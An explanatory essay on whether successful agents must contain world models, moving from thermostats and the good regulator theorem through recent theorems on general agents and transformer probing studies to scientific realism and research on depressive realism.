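
A pilot can steer across a current without seeing it by keeping two shore lights in line. When the lights drift apart, he turns the wheel until they line up again. Engineers call this feedback control. The usual example is a thermostat, which senses a room's temperature but not the weather, open window or guests that affect it.

Suppose a room would settle at d degrees without heating, and a thermostat with a target of 20°C adds 19 degrees of warming for every degree of shortfall. The room settles at the temperature y for which

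y = d + 19(20 − y), so y = (d + 380)/20

If d is 10°C, the room settles at 19.5°C and the heater supplies 9.5 degrees of warming. If d falls to 0°C, the room settles at 19°C and the heater supplies 19 degrees. The heating therefore follows the weather closely. Plotting one against the other would show the kind of function that Conant and Ashby called a model, but the thermostat contains only a target and a multiplier, and neither describes the weather.

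The computer scientist Richard Kennaway objects that the good regulator theorem leaves out all of control theory, including controllers that contain models. Conant and Ashby's regulator detects a disturbance and responds once, while an engineer's controller keeps sensing and correcting the variable it controls.

William Powers, an American engineer, built a theory of behaviour on this kind of control in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973). In *perceptual control theory*, people and animals vary what they do to keep what they perceive close to an internal reference value. A driver in a gusty crosswind keeps the view of the lane constant by steering against gusts that the driver cannot see. Higher levels of control set the references for lower ones, so a driver who decides to take an exit wants a different position in the road. In Powers's account, the same gust produces different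 movements in drivers who want different positions, so an observer cannot work out the response from the stimulus alone, which Watson had hoped to do. To find out what somebody is controlling, Powers proposed disturbing a variable and checking whether it moves much less than it would if nobody were controlling it. A positive result shows that the person controls the variable, but not that they could have predicted the disturbance.

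Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, applied a similar idea to machines. In 1991 he proposed that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from loops of perception and action without explicit representations (recounted in Richens, Abel and colleagues, *General agents contain world models*, 2025). If a robot can look to see where a wall is whenever it needs to, it has little reason to store a map of it.

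Delay is the most important limit on feedback. Suppose a ship is 10 metres to the right of its line, and every minute the helmsman orders a correction equal to the offset he sees, but each order takes effect a minute late. The offsets at successive minutes are 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0 and 10, and the ship keeps swinging indefinitely. A helmsman who allows for the order he has already given will stop after the first correction, with the ship on its line. To do this he needs a small internal model of what his last order is about to do. He could also manage without a model, but more slowly, by correcting only a quarter of the offset each time. The offsets would then shrink steadily after the first minute, from 10 metres to 7.5, 5, 3.1, 1.9 and so on. Fast control under delay is therefore better evidence of a model than slow control, although an engineer who knew the delay could have chosen the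 right multiplier in advance.

The thermostat also leaves the room below its target temperature, by half a degree in mild weather and a whole degree in cold. Engineers fix this by making the controller add up past shortfalls and increase the heating until the shortfall is gone. The *internal model principle*, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976, generalises this method. To cancel a kind of disturbance completely, and keep doing so when the room's properties change slightly, a controller must contain a mechanism that can produce the same pattern by itself. A running total can cancel steady cold because it stays constant once the shortfall is zero. To cancel a daily rise and fall in outdoor temperature, the controller needs a mechanism that oscillates once a day.

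Thobani raises his worry about this principle as well as about Conant and Ashby's theorem. The daily oscillator is a harder case for him than the anchored pilot, because it does carry information about how the weather behaves. But that information covers only the pattern of the disturbance, and the controller could not use it to decide, for example, whether to open a window.

### Beliefs supplied by an observer

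In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem that applies to every good regulator, including thermostats. To do so, they changed what it means to have a model. In their account, an observer attributes beliefs to the agent, and the theorem shows that the observer can always do this consistently.

Suppose a thermostat has two internal states, on and off. The room warms by 1°C a minute when the heating is on and cools by 1°C a minute when it is off. The thermostat switches off when it senses 23°C or more, switches on at 21°C or less, and otherwise stays as it is. Once it has settled into its cycle, the room is always at 21 or 22°C when the thermostat is on, and at 22 or 23°C when it is off. An observer can therefore treat each state as a belief that the room is at one of that state's two temperatures. These beliefs change correctly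 with the evidence. For example, if the heating is on at 22°C, the room warms to 23°C and the thermostat switches off, so the attributed belief changes from "21 or 22" to "22 or 23".

The general proof works the same way. Virgo and colleagues say that an agent regulates if there is a non-empty set R of pairs of agent and environment states, where every pair counts as success and the system never leaves R once inside. When the agent is in state x, the observer attributes to it the belief that the environment is in one of the states that R pairs with x. Because the system never leaves R, this belief stays true after every action and sensor reading. The proof covers deterministic systems that change in discrete steps, and Virgo and colleagues say it is not obvious how to extend it to systems that involve chance.

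The observer has a lot of freedom in how to interpret the thermostat. If any temperature from 19 to 25 degrees counts as success, a larger set R also works. "On" then means that the room is between 19 and 24 degrees, and "off" that it is between 20 and 25. Both interpretations fit the device, and nothing inside it makes one correct rather than the other.

Some of the attributed beliefs are trivial. A doorstop has a single state, so the belief an observer attributes to it never changes. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective who rules out suspects as clues come in, and whose attributed beliefs would follow what she really knows. They do not accept Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always begin by building a model. They prove that an agent regulates successfully if and only if an observer can interpret it this way, so someone who already knows that the thermostat keeps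 the room warm learns nothing more about its insides from the theorem.

### What choices between goals reveal

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked what follows if an agent, unlike a thermostat or a doorstop, can pursue many different goals. Their environment has a finite number of states. The agent can always see which state it is in and has some way of getting from any state to any other. If it takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The researchers define a *world model* as a set of estimates of all these probabilities.

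A simple goal is to bring about a certain state or action now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine simple ones in a fixed order, and the number of simple goals in the sequence is the goal's *depth*, n. A goal may also include alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine by a set series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault.

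Richens and colleagues do not require the agent to be perfect. Its failure rate δ limits how far it can fall short of the best possible agent:

chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success

This is a *regret bound*. If the best possible robot would repair the machine or find the engineer 80% of the time, a robot with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time. The theorem assumes this bound holds for every goal up to depth n, although the proof uses only a small selection of them.

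The proof is a method for working out a probability from the agent's choices. Suppose that a robot's push opens a sticky door with probability P, and an examiner wants to find P without touching the door or looking inside the robot. The examiner offers the robot a choice between two bets on its next 50 pushes. Pressing a red button bets that the door will open at most k times, and pressing a blue button bets that it will open more than k times. The robot returns to the door between pushes.

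If P is 0.5 and k is 10, a competent robot presses blue, since the door will almost certainly open more than 10 times. If k is 40, it presses red. The examiner raises k one step at a time and watches for the switch. At k = 24, red succeeds with probability 0.44 and blue with probability 0.56. A robot with δ = 0.1 can't press red there, because 0.44 is less than nine-tenths of 0.56. At k = 25 the two probabilities are swapped, so it can't press blue. It must switch at exactly 25, and 25/50 is the right value of P. The examiner can recover the whole world model from the robot's policy by repeating this for every state, action and result.

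A thermostat uses feedback, which corrects an error after it occurs. This would not work for the robot because it has to press a button before the first push, when there is no error to correct.

### How accurate the model has to be

In general the examiner's estimate P̂ is less exact than in this example. Richens and colleagues proved that its error is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

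With δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, the limit is about 0.105 for goals of depth 51 and 0.033 for goals of depth 501. (In the proof, a bet on 25 pushes has depth 51 because each push adds two steps and the choice of button adds one.) An agent that often fails can still reveal an accurate model if it handles long enough sequences. With δ = 0.9, the limit at depth 501 is 0.1, about the same as for the more reliable agent at depth 51.

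For rare events, however, the limit can be larger than P. If P is 0.01 and n is 51, the limit is about 0.021, roughly twice P. If the door opens on 1% of pushes, the chance that it stays shut for all 25 is 0.99²⁵, or about 78%, so a robot that knows the true figure will press red even at k = 0. A robot that thinks the door never opens will do the same. An agent can therefore meet the bound without having learned that a rare event is possible, even if that event could sink a ship in the harbour.

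The theorem also requires goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent pursues only immediate results, even perfect behaviour reveals nothing definite about the probabilities. Suppose a robot gets one attempt at the door and can push it or kick it. It should push whether the chances of success are 60% for pushing and 40% for kicking, or 90% and 10%. It needs to know which action is better, but not how likely either is to succeed.

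The researchers tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible results. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, then used a simpler version of the procedure to estimate the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps to 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. The theorem's guarantee didn't cover these agents, because all of them failed completely at some goals, so it is encouraging that the estimates were still good. But the researchers had built the agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it, so the experiment shows that choices can reveal an existing model and doesn't test whether an agent trained without one would acquire it.

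### Containing a model and using it

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents. They add that their theorem proves only that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses that model to plan. They make no claim about what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

Suppose an engineer works out the best action for every goal and every state and stores the answers in a table. A robot that looks up its actions in this table can satisfy the regret bound, and the examiner can recover P from its choices, but the robot never calculates a probability or imagines a future state. If an internal model only has to carry information about the environment, the table contains one. On Thobani's definition it probably doesn't, because the robot has no predictions to consult. Saying that the robot had learned the model would also be misleading, since the engineer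 did the learning.

Even so, the result is much stronger than Conant and Ashby's. The anchored pilot counts as a good regulator under their theorem because one action always works, whereas the robot's policy has to vary with the facts about the door because no single action works for all of the examiner's bets. The new theorem doesn't rule out Brooks's proposal for robots that do a few things well, but it gives reason to doubt that such methods could produce an agent that handles long and varied goals without taking in how its world works. Designers can still train an agent by trial and error, with no explicit model, but if the training succeeds, the policy will contain that information in some form.

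### Chance and hidden states

The 2025 theorem covers agents that observe their whole environment and never act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both conditions.

If the agent can choose at random, the method works only when its failure rate is below one half. Otherwise the agent could toss a coin between red and blue every time, which always gives it at least half the best possible chance of success, and the examiner would learn nothing. Below one half, it has to press the better button more often whenever the two bets differ enough, so the examiner looks for the point where the agent starts to favor the other button. The estimate is less accurate, and at depth 51, with δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, the limit on its error rises from 0.105 to about 0.19.

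The extension to hidden states is stranger. If every place looks the same to the robot, it never knows whether it is at the door. It can still reach the door by wandering at random, because its goals have no deadline. But it must press red or blue before it starts, and it needs to know P to choose well. Cifuentes notes that such an agent can achieve a goal without realising it. The agent would also have to get its knowledge of P from somewhere other than its own observations.

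The result depends on the examiner stating goals about the true state of the world, which the robot can't see. If the goals concerned only the robot's observations, and every state produced the same observation, all policies would be equally good and the robot would need no model. Cifuentes also warns that the result might fail if slow success counted for less than fast success, since wandering at random would no longer be the best way to reach the door.

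Cifuentes also simplified the goals. For agents that don't act at random, the examiner needs only goals with two alternatives, each a single sequence. For example, a robot might have to choose between making a door open twice in a row and having it stay shut once, where the door opens with probability P on each try. A perfect robot chooses the two openings only if P² is at least 1 − P, which requires P to be at least about 0.62. The examiner can narrow P down by varying the lengths of the two runs.

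### What an examiner can infer

An examiner who watches a pilot steer by keeping two lights in line learns that the pilot can steer, but very little about whether he knows the harbour. Seeing him do it well in gusty weather adds little evidence that he does. A quick, clean turn in a heavy ship is better evidence of knowledge, because the pilot has to act before the ship visibly responds, but he may know only how this ship handles.

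The examiner learns much more by choosing the tasks and making the pilot commit to his decisions in advance. She might name an unexpected berth, describe the wind and tide, and ask him to choose between two channels before the ship moves. One good choice could be luck or habit. If he chooses well across many berths, tides and multi-stage routes, his policy must contain a good deal of information about how the harbour behaves, even if he can't put it into words. This kind of test would be useful with a dog or a robot that can't state a probability.

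A poor result is harder to interpret. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent may have learned a world model and still exceed the regret bound because it plans badly, in which case their method can underestimate what the agent knows. A harbour pilot who knows every sandbank may choose the wrong channel because he miscalculates the tide, and an examiner who looked only at his choices could conclude that he had never learned the harbour.

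## Does successful prediction show that the model is true?

A barometer's needle falls before a storm because the needle and the weather both depend on air pressure. Suppose that in a certain harbour the pressure is low on 20% of days, that storms follow 70% of low-pressure days and 5% of the others, and that the needle always shows the pressure correctly. A harbour master who sees the needle at "low" should give a storm a probability of 0.7. If a child then pushes the needle to "low" on a day picked at random, the weather stays as it was, and the probability is just the average over all days:

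0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.18

Pushing the needle to "high" also gives 0.18, so nobody can prevent a storm that way.

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) write the first probability as P(storm | needle = low) and the second as P(storm | do(needle = low)), where "do" means that somebody has forced the value. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) similarly distinguishes passive AI models, which learn regularities from what they observe, from action-conditioned ones, which predict how the environment will respond to an action.

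A deckhand who believes that a barometer's needle causes storms will make the same forecasts as the harbour master, and earn the same Brier score, as long as nobody moves the needle. His model is false, but no number of forecasts made under those conditions will show this.

### Would success be a miracle?

Philosophers have mostly asked this question about scientific theories. Hilary Putnam defended scientific realism, the view that successful theories are at least roughly true. In *Mathematics, Matter and Method* (1975), he called it "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". If there were nothing like electrons, it would be astonishing that engineers can use electron theory to build working radios.

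This argument leaves out how many false theories there are. Suppose every true theory predicts well, and so do 5% of false ones. If scientists consider 10,000 theories, of which 100 are true, then 100 true theories and 495 false ones will succeed, and only 17% of the successful theories will be true. If half of the 10,000 are true, 95% of the successful ones will be true. The philosopher Colin Howson made this objection to Putnam in 2000. Success raises the probability that a theory is true, but how high it ends up depends on how good scientists are at thinking of true theories.

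Bas van Fraassen argued instead in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that the success of surviving theories is no surprise, because scientists drop theories that fail. This explains why textbooks are full of successful theories, but not why a particular theory keeps passing tests that nobody had thought of when scientists adopted it.

### Laudan's list

Larry Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981) answers Putnam with a list of a dozen theories that Laudan considered successful in their day and that scientists now reject, including the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the caloric theory of heat and the ether that was supposed to carry light. The list also includes phlogiston, although Yudkowsky used it as his example of a theory that predicts nothing. Some historical evidence supports Laudan on phlogiston. The chemist Joseph Priestley expected a heated lead compound to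 absorb "inflammable air", which he took to be rich in phlogiston, and to turn into metal, and it did.

Ptolemy's astronomy shows how a false theory can predict well. In his system a planet moves around a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moves around a larger circle, the deferent, with the Earth near the middle. A modern astronomer can find the direction of Mars from the Earth by taking the arrow from the sun to Mars and subtracting the arrow from the sun to the Earth. Ptolemy in effect combined the same two arrows. His deferent for Mars turns once in 687 days, which is how long Mars takes to go around the sun, and his epicycle reproduces the Earth's yearly motion. If we simplify every orbit to a circle travelled at constant speed, and his two circles have the right relative sizes, both systems give the same direction every night.

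In Ptolemy's model of Mars, the deferent has a radius of 60 units and the epicycle 39.5, a ratio of 1.519. The modern ratio of Mars's average distance from the sun to Earth's is 1.524. Ptolemy had therefore measured a real ratio closely, although he assigned it to circles that don't exist.

The two systems predict different phases for Venus. Ptolemy placed it nearer than the sun and always roughly in the sun's direction, so its sunlit side could never fully face the Earth. If Venus goes around the sun, it should look almost full when it is on the far side. Galileo saw the whole range of phases through a telescope in 1610. Astronomers had recorded the planets' positions in the sky for centuries without settling the matter, because that required a kind of observation that neither system had been built to fit.

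Realists have since narrowed their claim. John Worrall argued in *Structural Realism* (1989) that what survives from one theory to the next is structure. Augustin Fresnel assumed an ether when he worked out how much light a glass surface reflects. Physicists later gave up the ether, but his equations also follow from the later electromagnetic theory. Worrall's view is close to Korzybski's claim that a useful map has a structure similar to its territory's. It fits Ptolemy's ratio well, but it is of limited use to an examiner, because nobody can be sure which parts of a theory are the structure until a better theory replaces it.

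### Success as the definition of truth

Success semantics connects success with truth by definition. In *Facts and Propositions* (1927), Frank Ramsey considered a chicken that avoids caterpillars of a certain kind because eating them has made it ill. He suggested that the chicken's behaviour amounts to a belief that the caterpillars are poisonous, because avoiding them is useful if and only if they are. J. T. Whyte developed the idea in *Success Semantics* (1990). On his account, a belief's content is the condition that would guarantee the success of the actions the belief causes, whatever the agent wants.

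Because of the last clause, one lucky success is not enough to make a belief true. Suppose a pilot thinks a sandbar is 8 metres down when it is 9, and so waits for high water. He crosses safely, but with a more urgent cargo the same belief would make him miss a tide he could have used. To work out what he believes, an interpreter has to consider how he would act for many purposes.

The main objection is that no ordinary belief guarantees success. A pilot may correctly believe that the channel is deep enough and still run aground because the engine fails. If a belief's content must include everything that success requires, his belief about the channel is also about the engine, the rudder and any whales in the bay. Whyte could say that a true belief guarantees success as long as the pilot's other beliefs are also true. But that uses the notion of truth Whyte set out to explain, and it doesn't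 help if the pilot has no belief about whales.

### Does fitness beat truth?

In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021), Chetan Prakash, Donald Hoffman and colleagues argue that evolution has not given animals accurate perception, which would count against the idea that useful beliefs tend to be true. They compare two strategies for choosing between places using a sensory signal. The "Truth" strategy works out the most probable state of each place and picks the place where that state has the higher payoff in survival and offspring. The "Fitness" strategy picks the place with the higher average payoff, given the signal.

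For example, suppose the smell of one bush means a 40% chance that it holds 1 berry, a 30% chance of 9 and a 30% chance of 10. A second bush certainly holds 5. The most likely number of berries in the first bush is 1, so an animal following Truth goes to the second and gets 5. An animal following Fitness works out that the first bush holds 6.1 berries on average, so it goes there and eats more in the long run.

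The theorem says that if an animal can have |X| different perceptions, the chance that Fitness strictly beats Truth is at least

(|X| − 3) / (|X| − 1)

With 11 possible perceptions this is 80%, and with 101 it is 98%. The "chance" is taken over all possible ways of assigning payoffs and prior probabilities to states of the world. Hoffman concludes that perception is like a computer's desktop, where icons help the user get things done without resembling what goes on in the machine. (Some psychologists make a milder claim about people, that flattering illusions about themselves do them good.)

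The argument depends largely on two assumptions. First, most of the payoff functions it counts vary without any pattern, whereas in nature a bush with 9 berries is worth nearly as much as one with 10. Second, the Truth strategy discards most of the animal's information. An animal that kept all three probabilities for the first bush could multiply them by the payoffs and do exactly as well as Fitness, so the example is evidence against acting on a single best guess, not against accuracy.

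Manolo Martínez, in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* (2019), objected that Hoffman's argument works only for animals that react to a single cue. Suppose an animal smells how much water a pool holds and sees whether lions are near. The pool's value depends on both, so the animal does best if it first tracks the water and the lions separately. In 2022, Marlene Berke and colleagues reached a related result with evolutionary simulations. Selection tended to favour accurate perception when the simulated creatures had several goals and could not adjust their perception to their current goal. A creature that registered only "good pool" when it was thirsty would lack the information it needed when it wanted to bathe instead.

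### Taxi routes and the map of Manhattan

Researchers can examine a trained neural network more closely than an animal, and give it an environment whose true structure they know. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north, north-west", and the transformers had to predict the next direction. The training data included no map of the 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street.

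The researchers used three sets of routes: shortest paths, shortest paths on maps with slightly altered distances, and random wandering. All three networks gave a legal next turn almost 100% of the time, and 97% of the routes from the first network were the shortest possible.

Making legal moves is weak evidence that a model is true. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A program that picks a column at random, using no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full. They therefore devised a stricter test. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same onward routes should be possible from both. On this test, where a perfect map would score 1, the shortest-path network scored 0.10, the altered-distance network 0.05 and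 the random-walk network 0.50.

The researchers also tried to draw the street map implied by the random-walk network's routes. It contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the map looked much closer to Manhattan. They then introduced detours by sometimes replacing the network's choice with the legal turn it ranked lowest. With detours at 1% of moves, the shortest-path network's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%, and with detours at 10% it fell to 6%. The random-walk network still produced valid routes about half the time when detours replaced three-quarters of its moves.

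Later work suggests that the random-walk network did contain a faithful map of the city, although the earlier result looked like clear proof that a network can predict almost perfectly without one. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) could read the taxi's current intersection from the network's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They also altered that activity to place the taxi at a different intersection, one turn from its destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the network gave the correct turn from the new place in more than half of the trials, so it was using the map to choose turns.

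The network made mistakes when it misrepresented the taxi's location. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns, and when the signal for the right one weakens, a wrong one can take over. This happened mostly on long trips, while the taxi was still far from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of training and 5.4% of the map-drawing test. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct signal, the share of routes with no illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. They also checked 146 pairs of routes from the same-intersection test and found that the network represented the right intersection in every pair, including the 94 that failed.

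The original conclusion is better supported for the other two networks. By the same measure, Beckmann and colleagues could read only 12.7% of intersections from the shortest-path network, even though it reliably found shortest routes, and 17.1% from the network trained on altered distances. More intersections may have been readable from the random-walk network because its routes were more varied, including streets that no efficient driver would use. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because the random-walk network was also much larger and trained on 91 million routes, against 2.9 million for the shortest-path network.

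*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that deeper networks also did substantially better on the taxi task, while widening the layers hardly helped. When Beckmann and colleagues compared two 48-layer networks trained on random walks, the narrower one kept to real streets on 96.7% of routes, against 91.5% for the wider one. The narrower network's map was no better overall, but it lost track of its position about a third as often.

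### Kepler or Newton?

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on planets. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a transformer to predict the planets' next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

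They then trained the network further on a small sample of forces, to see whether it would easily learn Newton's law. It predicted the forces poorly. A program that searches for the best-fitting formula found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the researchers gave another model the true masses, velocities and relative positions, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

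*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. The 2025 study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so at the start of training, neighbouring bins were no more alike than distant ones. Even after training, the network's representation of space was imprecise, and it could hardly compute a force that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks plain numerical coordinates and added some noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

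The researchers also varied how many past positions a network could use. When it could use the last two, Newton's forces could be recovered almost exactly from its internal activity (R² of about 0.999, where 1 is perfect). Two positions are enough to estimate a planet's velocity, and the force then determines how that velocity changes. With 100 past positions, the R² for the forces was lower, at about 0.9, but it was 0.998 for the dimensions of Kepler's ellipse. This network seems to have fitted a curve to the orbit and continued it.

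The Keplerian network was the better predictor, because fitting an ellipse to many points averages out the noise. An examiner who judged only by forecasts would therefore prefer the network with the less fundamental model. Kepler's ellipses aren't false, but they give less information about what would happen if something changed. If the sun suddenly lost half its mass, the Earth would leave and never return, but someone who continued the old curve would expect it back in a year. If we treat the Earth's orbit as a circle of radius r, its speed is √(GM/r), where G is the gravitational constant and M is the sun's present mass. This equals the escape speed from the lighter sun, √(2G(M/2)/r).

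Liu and colleagues speculate that a network with Newton's forces would handle unfamiliar cases better. All of their simulated planets orbited a sun of the same mass, so even the Newtonian network could not learn how the force depends on that mass.

### What adapting to change requires

Richens and Everitt prove a general link between coping with change and having a *causal model*, which records which things influence which, and with what probabilities. Their theorem covers an agent that is told how its environment has changed and then makes a decision. If the agent still chooses well after every change in a large set, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct the causal model.

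Suppose the harbour master decides each morning whether to keep the ships in port, and a ship caught in a storm costs twice as much as a day's delay. She should keep them in when the chance of a storm is above 0.5. An examiner with a simulator tells her that the needle is stuck at "low". If she knows that the needle only shows the pressure, she puts the chance of a storm at 0.18 and lets the ships sail. The deckhand agreed with her every day until the needle stuck, but thinks that the needle causes storms, and so would put the chance at 0.7 and keep the ships in.

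The examiner can recover the numbers too. He tells her that the simulator will hold the pressure low every day and cancel a random fraction m of the storms. The chance of a storm is then 0.7 × (1 − m), so she should keep the ships in until m reaches 2/7, or about 29%, where the chance falls to 0.5. When she switches, he divides 0.5 by 5/7, the fraction of storms that remain, and gets 0.7, the chance of a storm at low pressure. The proof works similarly, by mixing changes in different proportions and finding where the best decision switches.

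If the agent's choices fall slightly short of the best, the examiner recovers an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion to the shortfall, and may miss weak influences. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a new treatment. To judge the patients' risks without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

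The theorem applies only to an agent that can cope with changes to every relevant variable, including hidden ones, which no human doctor can do. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would reveal part of the model. The proof also holds only if the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, as keeping ships in port doesn't affect the weather. Steering a ship falls outside the theorem because turning the wheel changes where the ship is, although Richens and Everitt think the result could be extended.

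### Why many goals are not enough

An agent that can pursue many goals in one environment must contain a model of how that environment responds to its actions, as in the example of the button-pressing robot. But Richens and colleagues, comparing their theorem with the earlier one, point out that the agent need not know which of two simultaneous things causes the other.

A hypothetical robot has a button that operates two lamps, X and Y. When it presses the button, both lamps come on 40% of the time, both stay off 40% of the time, only X comes on 10% of the time and only Y comes on 10% of the time. X may come on half the time, with a sensor that makes Y match X 80% of the time. The roles of X and Y could also be reversed. Both arrangements produce the same four percentages, and the robot can use those percentages to plan for any goal, such as getting both lamps on twice in a row.

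Now an electrician fixes lamp X permanently on. If Y copies X, Y will come on 80% of the time. If X used to copy Y, Y will still come on 50% of the time. The robot can't tell from its table which is true, and it wouldn't have needed to find out to pursue any further goal in the unaltered room. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. They add that the table already contains some causal knowledge, since it records the results of each button press.

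### Choosing what to change

To test whether an agent's model is accurate, an examiner should look for a change whose results the plausible models predict differently. Moving the needle would distinguish the harbour master from the deckhand, but a violent storm would not, even though it is unusual. Similarly, a new pilot may understand the tides or may only have memorised what usually happens in this harbour. The examiner could ask him how the current would run if a breakwater narrowed the entrance.

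A good answer supports his model only for changes of that kind. Newton's theory passed some very demanding tests. In 1846, Urbain Le Verrier used it to work out from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus where an unknown planet should be, and observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. Le Verrier later noticed a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit and proposed another unseen planet to explain it, but no such planet exists. Mercury's orbit rotates about 43 arcseconds a century (roughly an eightieth of a degree) more than Newton's theory predicts, and physicists could explain the difference only after Einstein had replaced Newton's account of gravity.

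## Are people who judge the world more accurately saner?

Many mid-twentieth-century psychologists thought it nearly self-evident that a healthy mind sees the world as it is. In *Current Concepts of Positive Mental Health* (1958), the social psychologist Marie Jahoda reviewed what her colleagues had proposed as signs of good mental health, beyond the absence of illness. *Positive Mental Health*, an encyclopedia article, lists the six groups she sorted their proposals into: attitude toward oneself, growth, integration, autonomy, perception of reality and mastery of the environment. The last two correspond roughly to prediction and control.

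Jahoda saw a difficulty in requiring "correct" perception, because one teacher may notice a child's limitations and another the same child's potential without either being mistaken. She asked instead for perception that is fairly free from "need-distortion", meaning that a person can take in facts they wish were different. This criterion concerns how someone handles evidence rather than how many true beliefs they have. A healthy parent who hopes a child is doing well at school looks for evidence and accepts it even if it is disappointing, while an unhealthy one either doesn't look or rejects what they find.

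She would also count mastery of the environment as a sign of health only where people agree that the situation's demands are reasonable. Meeting the demands of a prison or a harsh teacher's classroom may require behaviour that looks unhealthy by her other criteria, such as giving up all independence.

George Kelly, an American clinical psychologist, included failed prediction in his definition of disorder. *Personal Construct Psychology* (Winter, 2026) explains that Kelly saw people as something like scientists, who form hypotheses, test them, and then either revise the ones that fail or try to minimize the failures. They do this with "constructs", two-sided distinctions such as "exciting or dull". The Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology's *Diagnosis* quotes Kelly's 1955 definition of a disorder as "any personal construction which is used repeatedly in spite of consistent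 invalidation". For example, a man might divide everyone he meets into those who admire him and those who despise him, and keep expecting contempt from anyone who disagrees with him, however often they turn out to be friendly.

If Jahoda and Kelly were right, people with psychological disorders should on the whole judge the world less accurately than healthy people do. The most famous experiment on the question seemed to show the opposite.

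### The button and the light

According to the theory of learned helplessness, people become depressed when they learn that nothing they do makes any difference. The theory predicts that depressed people will underestimate how much control they have. Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson tested this on students in *Judgment of Contingency in Depressed and Nondepressed Students* (1979).

On each trial a student could press a button or leave it alone, and a green light then came on or stayed off. At the end the student estimated how much control the button gave. *Testing for depressive realism in a clinically depressed sample* (2018) sets out the usual formula for the right answer:

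ΔP = P(light | press) − P(light | no press)

If the light comes on after 75% of presses and on 25% of the trials without a press, control is 0.5. If it comes on 75% of the time whether or not the student presses, control is 0, even though the light often follows a press.

In all four of Alloy and Abramson's experiments, the depressed students judged their control with surprising accuracy. The other students overestimated their control when the button did nothing but the light came on often or earned them money. They underestimated it when the button did work but the result was unwelcome. Alloy and Abramson described the depressed students as "sadder but wiser", and psychologists now call the supposed effect *depressive realism*.

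The students counted as depressed only because they reported more symptoms than others on a questionnaire. Few people would say a mildly gloomy student and a cheerful one differ in sanity. The experiment is still a problem for Jahoda and Kelly, because the group with better mental health had less accurate beliefs.

### Are illusions good for people?

Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued more broadly in *Illusion and Well-Being* (1988) that most mentally healthy people think too well of themselves, exaggerate their control over events and expect too rosy a future. They also argued that these illusions help people be happy, care about others and work productively. Someone who overrates her chance of getting a job may apply for more jobs, and so be more likely to get one. If they are right, Jahoda's two criteria conflict, because a less accurate view of the world gives people more control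 over it.

Randall Colvin and Jack Block replied in *Do Positive Illusions Foster Mental Health?* (1994) that much of the evidence didn't show that the healthy people had illusions, because researchers had seldom checked people's opinions of themselves against an outside standard. Suppose 80% of drivers say they drive better than the median driver. At most 50% can be right, so at least 30% must be wrong, but the survey doesn't show which ones. If the mistaken drivers turned out to be the unhappy ones, the survey would count against Taylor and Brown.

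Colvin, Block and David Funder then compared people's descriptions of themselves with observers' descriptions of them. In their 1995 paper, people whose self-descriptions were more favourable than the observers' tended to have poor social skills and to be less well adjusted. Observers can be wrong too, especially about someone they dislike, but the study at least tested individuals.

Michael Dufner and colleagues (2019) later combined far more data, from 299 samples with about 127,000 people in all. People with inflated views of themselves tended to be happier and less depressed. Strangers liked them more than they liked others, but people who had known them for a long time did not.

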